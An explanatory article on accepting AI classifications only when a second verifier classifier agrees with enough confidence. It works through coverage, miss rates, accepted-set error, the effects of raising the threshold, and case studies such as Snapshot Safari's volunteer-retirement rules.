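# Accepting AI outputs only when a classifier agrees with enough confidence: coverage, missed errors and human review

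## What is the rule, and how is its performance measured?

In selective review, an AI system sorts or labels items, some of its labels take effect unchecked, and people check the rest. Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 customer messages a day, and a large language model files each one under billing, delivery, returns or technical faults. Most of the labels are right, but nothing marks the wrong ones, and paying staff to reread every message would defeat the purpose. So the retailer trains a second, smaller program on old messages that staff sorted by hand. This program reads each new message without access to the language model's answer, picks a category, and gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it favours that category. If the two categories match and the number is high enough, the message goes straight to the desk for that category, which may still be the wrong one. Otherwise,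 a person reads the message first.

The language model is the *producer*, and the second program is the *verifier*. The two are in *agreement* on a message when the verifier's top category is the same as the producer's. The number the verifier gives is its *confidence*, and the lowest acceptable confidence is the *threshold*, τ (the Greek letter tau). The *combined rule* accepts the producer's label if the two agree and the confidence is at least τ. Otherwise, it defers to a human reviewer.

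In symbols, write ŷ for the producer's label and p for the list of numbers that the verifier assigns to the possible categories. The rule accepts ŷ when

argmax p = ŷ  and  max p ≥ τ

where max p is the largest number in the list and argmax p is the category it belongs to.

### Where the verifier's number comes from

A classifier is a program that assigns an item to one of a fixed set of categories. Most modern classifiers compute a raw score for each category and then apply a function called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. This produces positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, raw scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for delivery, returns, billing and technical faults become 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. The verifier's label is then "delivery" and its confidence is 0.83. With a threshold of 0.80, the message passes if the producer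 also chose delivery. With a threshold of 0.90, it goes to a person, as it would at any threshold if the producer had chosen returns.

Reporting only the label discards most of this information. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a detector that sorts peer reviews into human-written, AI-generated and AI-refined, and gives the example of a review with probabilities of 0.48, 0.51 and 0.01 respectively. The detector still labels the review "AI-generated", although the first two probabilities are nearly equal, and someone may be falsely accused as a result.

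Confidence can also come from outside softmax. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses the largest softmax probability as an image classifier's confidence, but for two text tasks (the political leaning of news articles and the stance of a text on climate change) it uses a probability that a language model states along with its answer. Both kinds of score look like probabilities, but items scored 0.83 aren't necessarily right 83 times in 100. How closely scores match actual accuracy is the classifier's *calibration*, and the softmax formula doesn't guarantee a match.

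When the verifier's probabilities add up to 1 and τ is above one half, it is enough to check whether the verifier's probability for the producer's label reaches τ. Only one category can hold more than half of the total, so a label that passes this check must also be the verifier's top choice. When τ is below one half, the code must check both conditions, because the single check can accept a label that the verifier does not rank first. For example, with verifier probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 and a threshold of 0.40, a producer's label in second place would pass even though the verifier prefers another one.

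Other systems combine confidence and agreement differently. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a video-labelling system that accepts a label from a multimodal model (a language model that also takes in images or video) immediately if its confidence is high. Otherwise, a human annotator also labels the video, and the label is accepted if the two agree. If they disagree, a second human casts the deciding vote. This system needs only confidence or agreement to accept the model's label, whereas the combined rule requires both and is applied before any human review.

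### Counting what passes and what slips through

Each output is right or wrong, and the rule accepts it or defers it, which makes four boxes. Here is an invented day at the retailer, with a producer that errs on 4% of messages:

| | Accepted | Deferred | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer right | 7,880 | 1,720 | 9,600 |
| Producer wrong | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| All | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

*Coverage* is the share of all outputs that pass without human review, here 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%. The *deferral rate* is the remaining 20%. A *missed error* is a wrong output that the rule accepts. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong outputs that are accepted, 120 of 400, or 30%. The *accepted-set error*, which researchers usually call selective risk, is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, 120 of 8,000, or 1.5%. Because the rule accepts a label only when the verifier agrees with the producer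 with enough confidence, each missed error is also a *shared error*, meaning that both systems gave the same wrong answer.

"Error rate" could mean any of these. A vendor could advertise 1.5% and be correct. A manager who bought the check in order to catch misfiled messages would find that it lets three in ten of them through, and would be correct too. One identity connects the two figures:

miss rate = accepted-set error × coverage ÷ producer's error rate

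In the example, the miss rate is 0.015 × 0.80 ÷ 0.04 = 0.30, where 0.04 is the producer's error rate. If coverage stays at 80% and the accepted-set error at 1.5%, but the producer gets 20% of messages wrong, the miss rate falls to 6%. If the producer gets only 2% wrong, the miss rate rises to 60%. On its own, an accepted-set error may therefore reflect the producer's performance more than the check's.

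A fair baseline is a rule that accepts 80% of messages at random. On average, it would miss 80% of the errors, and its accepted-set error would equal the producer's error rate of 4%. The retailer's rule misses 30% of the errors and has an accepted-set error of 1.5%, both three-eighths of the baseline figures.

The same arithmetic can be applied to published results. *Sem-Detect* reports that at a threshold of 0.80, the detector classifies 79% of reviews by itself, with 94.7% accuracy. The accepted-set error is therefore 5.3%, which amounts to about 4 missed errors for every 100 incoming reviews. To calculate the miss rate, one also needs the detector's error rate with no threshold.

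*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues for dividing the missed errors, or "silent" failures, by all outputs, accepted or not. It calls the result generalized risk. For the retailer it is 120 in 10,000, or 1.2%, which is also the error rate that would remain if reviewers corrected every deferred mistake. Generalized risk suits someone comparing systems before any particular case has come in, while selective risk suits a patient whose scan the system has already accepted and who wants to know the chance that the result is wrong. The usual summary score averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. When Traub and colleagues replaced it with one based on generalized risk, the ranking of methods changed on five of six datasets.

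A single score for overall performance needs careful interpretation. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that may decline to answer, includes a measure of the share of outputs that are either accepted and right or deferred and wrong. The retailer's rule scores 81.6% on this measure, while accepting every label unchecked would score 96%. The rule scores lower because it sent 1,720 correct labels to a person, and the measure counts each of these as heavily as a missed error. Whether a wasted minute of staff time is as bad as a lost complaint depends on the business.

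Coverage and the deferral rate can be calculated from the system's logs. The other measures require the right answer for each message in a sample. The sample must include accepted messages, which nobody normally reads.

### Rejection and double checking

Machines that can decline to answer date from the early days of machine reading. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) dealt with recognising printed characters corrupted by wear and noise. Its design had a channel for each character and another for rejection, and aimed, among other things, for the lowest possible error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), set out an optimum rejection rule and the general relation between the two rates. The cut-off should depend on how undesirable errors and rejections are.

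*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gave the terms coverage and risk their present form. It treats a system as a classifier paired with a selection function that determines whether the classifier's answer is accepted. Coverage is the average of the selection function over the items the system will receive, and risk is the average loss on the accepted items. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definitions to compare 18 methods on 44 datasets, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies them to language models.

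El-Yaniv and Wiener had already studied agreement within that theory, for problems in which some candidate classifier is perfect but nobody knows which. They proved that accepting an item only when every candidate that fits the training data gives it the same label avoids all errors, and that no other error-free rule can accept more. They noted that this differs from the common practice of putting a threshold on scores. The proof requires the perfect classifier to be among those that agree, and a retailer with two fallible systems has no guarantee of that.

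In the days of punched cards, a second operator double-checked each record by retyping it on a machine called a verifier, which compared the new keystrokes with the holes in the card. If everything matched, the machine notched the card. If something differed, the operator could retype it.

In medicine, the case for a second reader came from tuberculosis screening. In *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, Yerushalmy (1947) analysed chest X-rays of about 1,200 people, taken with four techniques and read independently by five experts. On the standard film, one expert marked 50 cases as positive and another marked 100. Yerushalmy also reasoned that when one reader sees the same chest on two kinds of film, matching readings are probably right, while conflicting readings leave the person's status undetermined. In the same journal issue, Francis J. Weber, chief of the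 Tuberculosis Control Division, relayed a suggestion that at least two interpreters read every survey film.

Yerushalmy also measured sensitivity, the probability that a test correctly identifies a positive case. If the test is for wrong outputs rather than a disease, the miss rate is 1 minus the sensitivity. To learn who was truly positive, the investigators had to rely on one of the tests they were assessing. Estimating a miss rate from human labels presents a similar problem, because the people who supply the labels also make mistakes.

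Double reading, now used in breast screening, caught on slowly. Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, suggests several reasons, including a workload that might almost double and radiologists' wish to keep diagnosis in their own hands. In the standard procedure described in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, two readers each decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. If both decide against it, the case ends there, and if they disagree, it goes to arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tests what happens when AI replaces the second reader, in 50,000 women from two NHS centres.

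The combined rule takes the second, independent label from double reading and the confidence cut-off, below which a machine's answer does not count, from Chow's line of work.

### A separate verifier and a model that checks itself

Many systems have no second model and rely on the producer's own confidence. According to Pugnana and colleagues, the most popular technique of this kind sets a threshold on the classifier's own largest softmax value. Luo and colleagues train a language model to state a confidence with its answer, so that right answers tend to rank above wrong ones. In these systems, the label being checked is always the top label, so the agreement condition always holds and the combined rule reduces to a confidence threshold.

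Running the same model twice can restore some disagreement, but only the kind that appears when a radiologist rereads their own films. Lysen recounts that in studies from the late 1940s, readers disagreed with other readers in about 30% of cases and with their own earlier readings in about 20%. A second reading by the same person exposes inconsistency, but not a mistake they make both times. Researchers at Britain's National Coal Board also noted in 1960 that doctors tended to remember films, especially doubtful ones, even several months later, so the second reading was not always a fresh one.

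Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish three types of reject mechanism: those that work without the predictor's output, those that use it, and single models that both predict and decline. The combined rule has features of the first two. The verifier produces its label without any information from the producer, so a company can add one to a language model whose internal scores it cannot see. But the decision to accept or defer uses the producer's output, because it compares the two labels.

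A separate verifier may still be a poor check on the first model. In the video-labelling system, replacing human annotators with more models would have saved labour, but *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* explains that a second or third multimodal model often just repeats the first one's label. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) treats agreement among models as a signal that should not be relied on until someone has measured how it relates to correctness.

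## How does each condition change what passes, what is missed and what is deferred?

The agreement and confidence requirements each send some outputs to a person, but not always the same ones. In an invented example that separates their effects, the retailer tries its check on 1,000 messages from a harder inbox, after staff have determined the right category for each. The producer gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The verifier's confidence counts as high if it is at least 0.9, and as low otherwise.

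| Verifier's response | Producer right | Producer wrong | All | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, high confidence | 630 | 12 | 642 | 1.9% |
| Agrees, low confidence | 180 | 18 | 198 | 9.1% |
| Disagrees, low confidence | 80 | 50 | 130 | 38.5% |
| Disagrees, high confidence | 10 | 20 | 30 | 66.7% |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0% |

The verifier's confidence applies to its own label, not the producer's. High confidence is therefore evidence for the producer's label when the two labels match and against it when they differ. This is why the worst row in the table is one where the verifier disagrees with high confidence. The verifier was still wrong in 10 of that row's 30 cases, where the producer had the right category.

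### Five rules on the same messages

The retailer could turn these two signals into at least five rules:

| Rule | Accepted | Coverage | Missed errors | Miss rate | Accepted-set error | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 840 | 84.0% | 30 | 30% | 3.6% | 16.0% |
| Confidence only | 672 | 67.2% | 32 | 32% | 4.8% | 32.8% |
| Both (the combined rule) | 642 | 64.2% | 12 | 12% | 1.9% | 35.8% |
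| Either | 870 | 87.0% | 50 | 50% | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| Reject only confident disagreement | 970 | 97.0% | 80 | 80% | 8.2% | 3.0% |

The combined rule misses the fewest errors but requires the most reviews, including 270 of correct labels. Rejecting only confident disagreement requires the fewest reviews. Staff read 30 messages, 20 of which have wrong labels, and the other 80 errors are missed.

In this example, the confidence-only condition defers about twice as many messages as the agreement-only condition and still misses two more errors. It does worse because it doesn't check the producer's label, so it passes the 30 messages where the verifier gives very high confidence to a different category. The counts are invented and a different verifier could reverse the ranking, but researchers who look for wrong labels in datasets have found the same weakness.

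Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, used classifiers to check image labels from other sources and ranked the labels from most to least suspicious. One ranking used the classifier's probability for the given label, and another used its highest probability for any category. On a set of small pictures with artificially introduced label errors, the 100 most suspicious labels by given-label probability contained errors at five times the overall rate. The 100 most suspicious by highest probability contained errors at 0.3 times the overall rate, worse than picking at random. This makes sense because a wrong label doesn't make the picture less clear, so the classifier stays confident about what it shows.

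The result was less one-sided for naturally occurring errors. On photographs of food, top probability did slightly better over the first 100 labels, finding errors at 5.3 times the overall rate against 5.0. It did worse, at 2.7 times against 3.8, when Kuan and Mueller extended the list to as many labels as there were errors. They concluded that scores which ignore the given label perform poorly overall.

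Doctors who combine two tests face a similar choice of rules. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* describes an OR rule, or "believe the positive", which makes a diagnosis if either test is positive, and an AND rule, or "believe the negative", which requires both to be positive. Here, disagreement and low confidence each count as a positive test for a wrong label. The combined rule is therefore an OR rule, because it defers a message if either occurs, even though it requires both agreement and enough confidence to accept one.

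The OR rule catches more cases and raises more false alarms. How many more depends on how the two tests are related. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas that multiply the tests' separate rates, which works if the tests err independently. For the retailer, disagreement misses 30% of errors and low confidence misses 32%, so if the two were independent, both would miss 9.6%. In the table, both miss 12%, because the verifier is confident more often on the errors it shares with the producer (12 of 30) than on the others (20 of 70).

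With those same separate miss rates, the combined miss rate could be anything from zero to 30%, so the retailer has to test both conditions on the same messages rather than in two separate trials. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, an OR rule's false alarm rate is at most the sum of the two separate rates. Disagreement flags 90 right labels and low confidence flags 260, but the combined rule defers 270 rather than 350 because 80 are flagged for both reasons.

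### What an extra review buys

Suppose reviewers correct every wrong label they read, though real reviewers don't always do so. Requiring agreement alone then takes 160 reviews and catches 70 errors, or 2.3 reviews per error. Adding the threshold requires 198 more reviews and catches 18 more errors, or 11 reviews per additional error. The combined rule takes 358 reviews to catch 88 errors, and its average of 4.1 reviews per error doesn't show this difference between the two conditions.

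With the threshold, staff find one error for every 11 messages they review. If they read at random from the 840 messages left after the agreement check, they would need 28 reviews per error, so the threshold is about two and a half times as efficient as chance. Reading at random from the whole inbox would take only ten reviews per error, because the agreement check would not yet have removed most of the errors.

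The number of catches credited to each condition also depends on which condition is counted first. If the retailer starts with the threshold, it catches 68 errors in 328 reviews, or 4.8 reviews per error. Adding agreement then catches 20 more errors in 30 more reviews, or 1.5 reviews per error. The final rule is the same, but agreement is now credited with 20 of the 88 catches instead of 70. Anyone who reports one condition's contribution therefore needs to state what was already in place.

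*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which studies systems that label images pixel by pixel, uses the inverse measure of efficiency, percentage points of error removed per percentage point deferred. One policy removed about 55% of the error by deferring 12.1% of pixels, a ratio of 4.56. Another removed 79.5% by deferring 25%, a ratio of about 3.2. In the retailer's example, the ratio is 4.4 for agreement and 0.9 for the threshold's extra reviews. A more efficient policy may remove fewer errors, so a business that can handle more reviews may reasonably choose a less efficient one.

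Real counts also show diminishing returns from deferring more answers. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports on a model that answered 1,218 test prompts and got 89 (7.3%) wrong. Deferring the 243 least confident answers would catch 64 of these errors, at 3.8 reviews per error. Catching the remaining 25 would take another 548 reviews, or 22 per error. Only the 427 most confident answers, which contained no errors, would then be accepted without review.

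A higher confidence threshold can also send many more predictions to review without catching any more errors. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies defects on industrial surfaces and sends every prediction with confidence below 0.90 to a person. In a test on 270 images, 237 predictions went to review. The classifier made two mistakes, both among the 14 images with confidence below 0.60, so a threshold of 0.60 would have sent both to review with 223 fewer reviews overall. However, two errors are too few to justify lowering the threshold to 0.60.

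### Raising the threshold

Some effects of a higher threshold are certain. Let A(τ) be the set of outputs that the combined rule accepts at threshold τ, and take two thresholds with τ₁ < τ₂. Any output in A(τ₂) has matching labels and a confidence of at least τ₂. Its confidence is therefore also above τ₁, so the output belongs to A(τ₁) too. In symbols,

A(τ₂) ⊆ A(τ₁)  whenever  τ₁ < τ₂

Raising the threshold can remove outputs from the accepted set but never add any, so coverage can't rise and the deferral rate can't fall. The number of missed errors can't rise either, because any wrong output that is still accepted was also accepted at the lower threshold. Since the total number of wrong outputs doesn't change, the miss rate can't rise.

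The proof holds regardless of how good the confidence score is, even if the verifier assigns scores at random. It requires the messages, labels and scores to stay the same, so the guarantee no longer applies if the retailer retrains the verifier while raising the threshold.

The accepted set may shrink in large jumps, though, particularly if a language model states its confidence as a percentage. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested six models and found that they used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68.4% of cases, so a threshold on that score accepts either at least 68.4% of the answers or none.

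Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, show how having few distinct confidence values limits the choice of threshold. On a standard test of telling positive from negative sentences, the model Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. One threshold deferred 23.6% of the answers and left 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next one up deferred 39.7% and left 98.7%, so a team that needed 98% accuracy had to defer 39.7% of the answers. They then smoothed the scores using the probabilities with which the model chose each digit, so that a "95" received a lower score when its digits were less probable. With the smoothed scores, the model reached 98% accuracy while deferring 28.1%.

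The proof covers counts, and the accepted-set error is a ratio. When the threshold rises, both its top and its bottom can fall, and the bottom may fall faster. Suppose that at τ = 0.99 the retailer's combined rule accepts 300 right labels and 9 wrong ones:

| Threshold | Right labels accepted | Missed errors | Coverage | Accepted-set error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 630 | 12 | 64.2% | 1.9% |
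| 0.99 | 300 | 9 | 30.9% | 2.9% |

The stricter threshold removed 333 messages from the accepted set, of which only 3 were wrong. That 0.9% error rate is lower than the 1.9% in the set as a whole, so a message that passes is now more likely to be wrong than before. In general, a higher threshold raises the error rate of the accepted set whenever the outputs it removes are more accurate than those it keeps. The retailer now misses three fewer errors, but has to review 111 more messages for each one.

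Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, turn this into a running account. For a target error rate α, each accepted wrong answer adds 1 − α, each accepted right answer subtracts α, and deferred answers count for nothing. The system meets the target if the total is zero or less. With a target of 2%, the retailer's totals are

at τ = 0.90:  12 × 0.98 − 630 × 0.02 = −0.84

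at τ = 0.99:  9 × 0.98 − 300 × 0.02 = +2.82

A manager who raised the threshold to be safe would break a target that the lower threshold met. The total can move in either direction, because removing a wrong answer improves it and removing a right one worsens it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) makes the same point about accuracy among accepted outputs. A well-known method of choosing thresholds depends on a loss that never rises as the threshold rises, so *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) develops separate guarantees for losses that can.

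In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) proved that the reversal cannot happen under certain conditions. They define a prediction's margin as the classifier's confidence, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. Their result applies when the margins are spread symmetrically around their average and the tail on the wrong side thins out at least as fast as an exponential curve, as in a bell curve. Raising the threshold then steadily improves accuracy if the classifier is right at least half the time to begin with, and steadily worsens it otherwise.

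Most classifiers in use are right far more than half the time, and Jones and colleagues offer this as a reason why thresholds usually help on average. The retailer's verifier is an exception because it has nine errors at the very top of its scale, where a bell curve would have almost none. In real data, Jones and colleagues found a case where raising the threshold improved average accuracy but lowered accuracy within a subgroup. The classifier judged hair colour from photographs of celebrities, and it was right less than half the time on that subgroup, its worst.

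Raising the confidence threshold can help in one population and hurt in another. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models that take in images and text whether brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were. Gemma-4-12B's confidence averaged 0.97 for "yes" answers and 0.905 for "no" answers, and these averages were almost the same whether the answers were right or wrong. In healthy volunteers every "yes" is wrong, so raising the threshold tends to discard the correct "no" answers first. In patients treated for brain tumours, "yes" was right more often than "no", so raising the threshold tended to help.

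At an allowed error rate of 10%, the best threshold for Gemma-4-12B kept 24.4% of the patients' scans, and no other model kept more than 2.5%. At 5%, no threshold met the limit for any of the eight models, even though Sabbaghziarani and colleagues used the correct answers to search every possible value. If a score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, there may be no threshold strict enough to meet the error limit.

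### When the agreement check is redundant

A single test, p(ŷ) ≥ τ, can replace both conditions if the verifier's probabilities add up to 1, its confidence is the largest of those probabilities, and τ is above 0.5. Here, p(ŷ) is the verifier's probability for the producer's label.

The combined rule and this test accept the same outputs. Any output that the combined rule accepts passes the test, because the producer's label is then the verifier's top choice. Any output that passes the test also meets both conditions, because the other categories share less than half of the probability and so none of them can be the top choice.

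Adding a comparison of labels to the test p(ŷ) ≥ τ changes nothing. The comparison matters if the test uses only the verifier's largest probability, as the confidence-only rule does. In the retailer's example, that rule accepts the 30 confident disagreements, 20 of which are errors.

The result also explains why some of the five rules did badly. With only two categories, p(ŷ) puts every output on a single scale:

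| p(ŷ) | Verifier's response |
|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | Agrees, high confidence |
| Between 0.5 and 0.9 | Agrees, low confidence |
| Between 0.1 and 0.5 | Disagrees, low confidence |
| 0.1 or less | Disagrees, high confidence |

Three of the rules are cut-offs on this scale: the agreement-only rule at 0.5, the combined rule at 0.9, and rejecting only confident disagreement at 0.1. The confidence-only rule accepts both ends of the scale and defers the middle. The "either" rule defers only the band between 0.1 and 0.5, so it also accepts the bottom end. In the retailer's table, the share of errors rises with each step down the scale, so these last two rules accept the most suspect messages while sending better ones to staff. With the retailer's four categories, the 0.5 boundary is only approximate, because a label can rank first with less than half of the total, but a confident disagreement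 still leaves the producer's label with at most 0.1.

When τ is below one half, the agreement check can reject outputs that the single test would accept, because the verifier's second-choice label can still reach the threshold. For example, with three categories and τ = 0.35, the producer's label passes the single test with a probability of 0.38 even if the verifier gives another category 0.45.

A threshold can also be too low to have any effect. With three categories, the largest probability is always at least one third, so a threshold at or below that excludes nothing and the combined rule reduces to agreement only. The threshold must be between one third and one half for the confidence check and the label comparison each to exclude outputs that the other would accept. With two categories, that range disappears. With fifty, it runs from 0.02 to 0.5, and low thresholds are more plausible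 because a label with a probability of 0.4 can be far ahead of the 49 others.

The gap between the classifier's score for the producer's label and its highest score for any other label measures both agreement and strength. It is positive when the classifier's top choice matches the producer's label, and a larger positive gap means a stronger preference for that label. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) computes the gap from the classifier's raw scores before softmax and compares it with simple disagreement and with measures based on the probability of the given label. Averaging the classifier's probabilities over the course of training and then taking the gap detected wrong labels best in most of the paper's settings. A cut-off on the gap doesn't accept the same outputs as a cut-off on confidence. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and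 0.05 have a higher top value than 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27, but a much smaller gap.

*RobustDefect-LLM* includes a redundant condition. It requires the top category to have a confidence of at least 0.90 and to lead the second by at least 0.10. Four test images failed the lead requirement, but all four had also failed the confidence test, so the lead requirement sent no additional images to human review "in this experiment". It can never send any, because if the top category has at least 0.90, the rest share at most 0.10 and the lead is at least 0.80. A lead below 0.10 is possible only if the top probability is under 0.55.

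The condition that τ exceeds one half applies to the verifier's original probabilities. Developers often rescale confidence scores to bring them closer to actual accuracy. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out that rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the available trade-offs between coverage and error unchanged. But it changes what a given threshold means. If the rescaling turns an original 0.45 into 0.80, a threshold of 0.80 is equivalent to an original threshold of 0.45, which is below one half, so the code must compare the labels again.

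### Confidence from another source

The proof requires that the label and the confidence come from the same list of numbers and that the list adds up to 1. If the confidence comes from another source, one or both conditions may not hold.

If the producer supplies the confidence and the verifier only a label, a message can meet one condition and fail the other. With a threshold of 0.9, a message fails only on agreement if the producer labels it "delivery" with confidence 0.95 and the verifier labels it "returns". It fails only on confidence if both label it "delivery" but the producer's confidence is 0.55. Dropping either condition would let one of these messages through. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) uses a rule of this type. It defers a diagnosis if the classifier's confidence is too low. It also defers one, however high the confidence,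 if a separate check finds no supporting evidence in the notes or another finds a high risk of language problems.

The same threshold may also be more lenient when a model rates its own work. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) had six models rate their confidence in the same answer, presented as either the model's own or the user's. On multiple-choice questions, stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. A threshold of 0.9 on a producer's confidence in its own label may therefore pass messages that would be held back if the same model were rating someone else's label.

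Stated percentages also break the requirement that the numbers add up to 1. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of four options separately, only one of which could be right. The average total ranged from roughly 135% to 315%, depending on how they asked and whose answer it appeared to be. A verifier questioned this way might give delivery 80% and returns 90%. If the producer chose delivery and the threshold is 0.75, the test p(ŷ) ≥ τ passes even though the verifier rates returns higher. Dividing each percentage by the total would restore the equivalence, but if the other categories got nothing, the two figures would become 47% and 53%, and neither would reach the threshold.

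Many verifiers output only one label and one percentage, such as "returns, 90%". If the producer chose "delivery", there is no p(ŷ) to test, so the only option is to compare the labels.

Repeated sampling restores the equivalence. A developer can ask the verifier the same question several times and use the share of answers that name each category as the confidence in that category, as Merdjanovska and colleagues did with four samples. These shares do add up to 1. A threshold of 0.75 then means that at least three of the four answers must match the producer's label, so a single count tests both agreement and confidence. But with four samples, the retailer can choose between only two thresholds above one half, three out of four or all four.

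## What happened where both conditions were used?

### Wildlife photographs

Snapshot Safari is a network of cameras in eastern and southern Africa that take pictures when something warm moves in front of them. By 2020 it had about 1,500 cameras and produced more than three million pictures a year. In a typical survey, about 80% of camera triggers record only grass or shrubs. Volunteers sort the pictures on a website called Zooniverse. From 2019, the project also used a model's predictions to decide how many volunteers had to look at each picture. The model was the producer and the volunteers did the verifier's job, so people still checked the pictures that passed, but the project needed fewer volunteers to do it.

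Zooniverse had tried a simpler rule in the last quarter of 2017 on Camera CATalogue, a project with South African pictures. Marco Willi, a master's student at the University of Minnesota, ran the trial. If the first volunteer agreed with the model, the picture was retired. Otherwise, a second volunteer looked at it. As Zooniverse described it, the rule used agreement alone, and it sped up sorting by 43% for pictures that showed vehicles or just vegetation. Volunteers could also use a phone app to swipe left if they agreed with the model and right if they disagreed. People who have seen the model's answer may be inclined to accept it, so a swipe in agreement is weaker evidence than a matching label from someone who hasn't seen it.

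Snapshot Safari's own rules added confidence. In May 2019, the project's research manager, Huebner (2019), in *Machine learning and citizen science…a winning combination!*, announced two of them:

- If the model predicted "empty" with a confidence of at least 50%, two volunteers who confirmed this were enough to retire the picture.
- If it predicted "human" with a confidence of at least 80%, two confirmations were again enough.

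Previously, 10 or even 20 people might have viewed an empty picture. Pictures of zebras and wildebeest, which volunteers see most often and identify easily, also needed fewer views. Huebner reported that, in simulations, the model was right 99.6% of the time when it called a picture empty with at least 50% confidence.

The 50% threshold for empty pictures probably had no effect. *Crowdsourcing, computing, and conservation* (Palmer, Huebner and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that separates empty pictures from the rest. It has only two categories, so its top probability can never be below 50%. If the 2019 version worked the same way, the rule for empty pictures required only agreement, though from two people instead of one. The 80% threshold for pictures of humans could exclude some predictions.

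Palmer and colleagues also tested this model without volunteers. It was right on 96.0% of the test pictures, and on 99.5% of those where its confidence was above 95%, which made up 74.4% of the set. In 1,000 pictures, it would make about 40 errors. Accepting the confident predictions would miss about 4 of them and leave 256 pictures for people to review, who would find an error in about one in seven. These figures are for a confidence threshold alone, on pictures from sites that the model had trained on. Palmer and colleagues expected tests on new sites to be more realistic. A second model, which identified species, was right 89.3% of the time overall and 97.2% of the time when its confidence was high. The volunteers' pooled answers were right 97.9% of the time.

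In the live system, software called Caesar compared each volunteer's answer with the model's prediction to determine whether to keep showing the picture. Between 2 and 10 people checked whether it contained an animal. If it did, another 5 to 20 recorded the species, number and behaviour, with fewer needed when they agreed with the model. Common, rare and sensitive species each had their own rules, and difficult pictures got the most volunteers. The rules for empty pictures were deliberately cautious, because losing data by discarding a picture of an animal is worse than using a little of the volunteers' time on an empty one.

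After the change, the average number of volunteers per picture fell from 16.0 to 8.1 in the Serengeti project and from 18.9 to 8.9 in another project. The time needed to sort six months of Serengeti pictures fell from 452 days to 209. Palmer and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to before. The new rules could also retire a picture early because volunteers agreed with one another, so the model may not account for the whole reduction. A trial that randomly assigned pictures to the old or new rules would have shown the effect of the change more clearly. The results are also dated, since they come from image models built between 2017 and 2021.

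### Filters for generated training data

Developers often train one model on examples that another has generated. If a developer prompts an image generator for a dog, the image gets the label "dog", whether or not it looks like one. The generator is the producer, and a classifier can act as the verifier by checking whether the image shows a dog.

Rejecting a good picture matters less here than at the retailer. The program discards rejected examples without review and can generate more, so a strict filter wastes only some computing time. Researchers also measure success differently, usually by training a classifier on the filtered examples and testing its accuracy. This shows how useful the filter is but not its miss rate.

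Tong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning…*, use a filter close to the combined rule. Their method lets several organisations train a shared image classifier without sharing their pictures. Each organisation sends a short numerical summary of its pictures to a central server, which generates similar ones for every category. A model called CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, then compares each generated picture with all the category names. The filter first requires CLIP's top category to be the one requested. Then it measures how spread out CLIP's probabilities are, using their entropy:

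H = −(1 ÷ log C) × Σ p(c) log p(c)

C is the number of categories, p(c) is the probability of category c, and Σ sums over all categories. H is 0 if one category has all the probability and 1 if all categories are equally likely. The filter keeps a picture only if H is at most 0.3.

Unlike a confidence threshold, a limit on entropy can reject a picture with a higher top probability than one it accepts. With four categories, probabilities of 0.86, 0.14, 0 and 0 give an H of 0.29, so the picture passes. If the top category has 0.90 and the other three share the rest equally, H is 0.31 and the picture fails. The limit also becomes looser as the number of categories grows. With fifty, a picture could pass with its probability split almost equally among three categories, which gives an H of 0.28.

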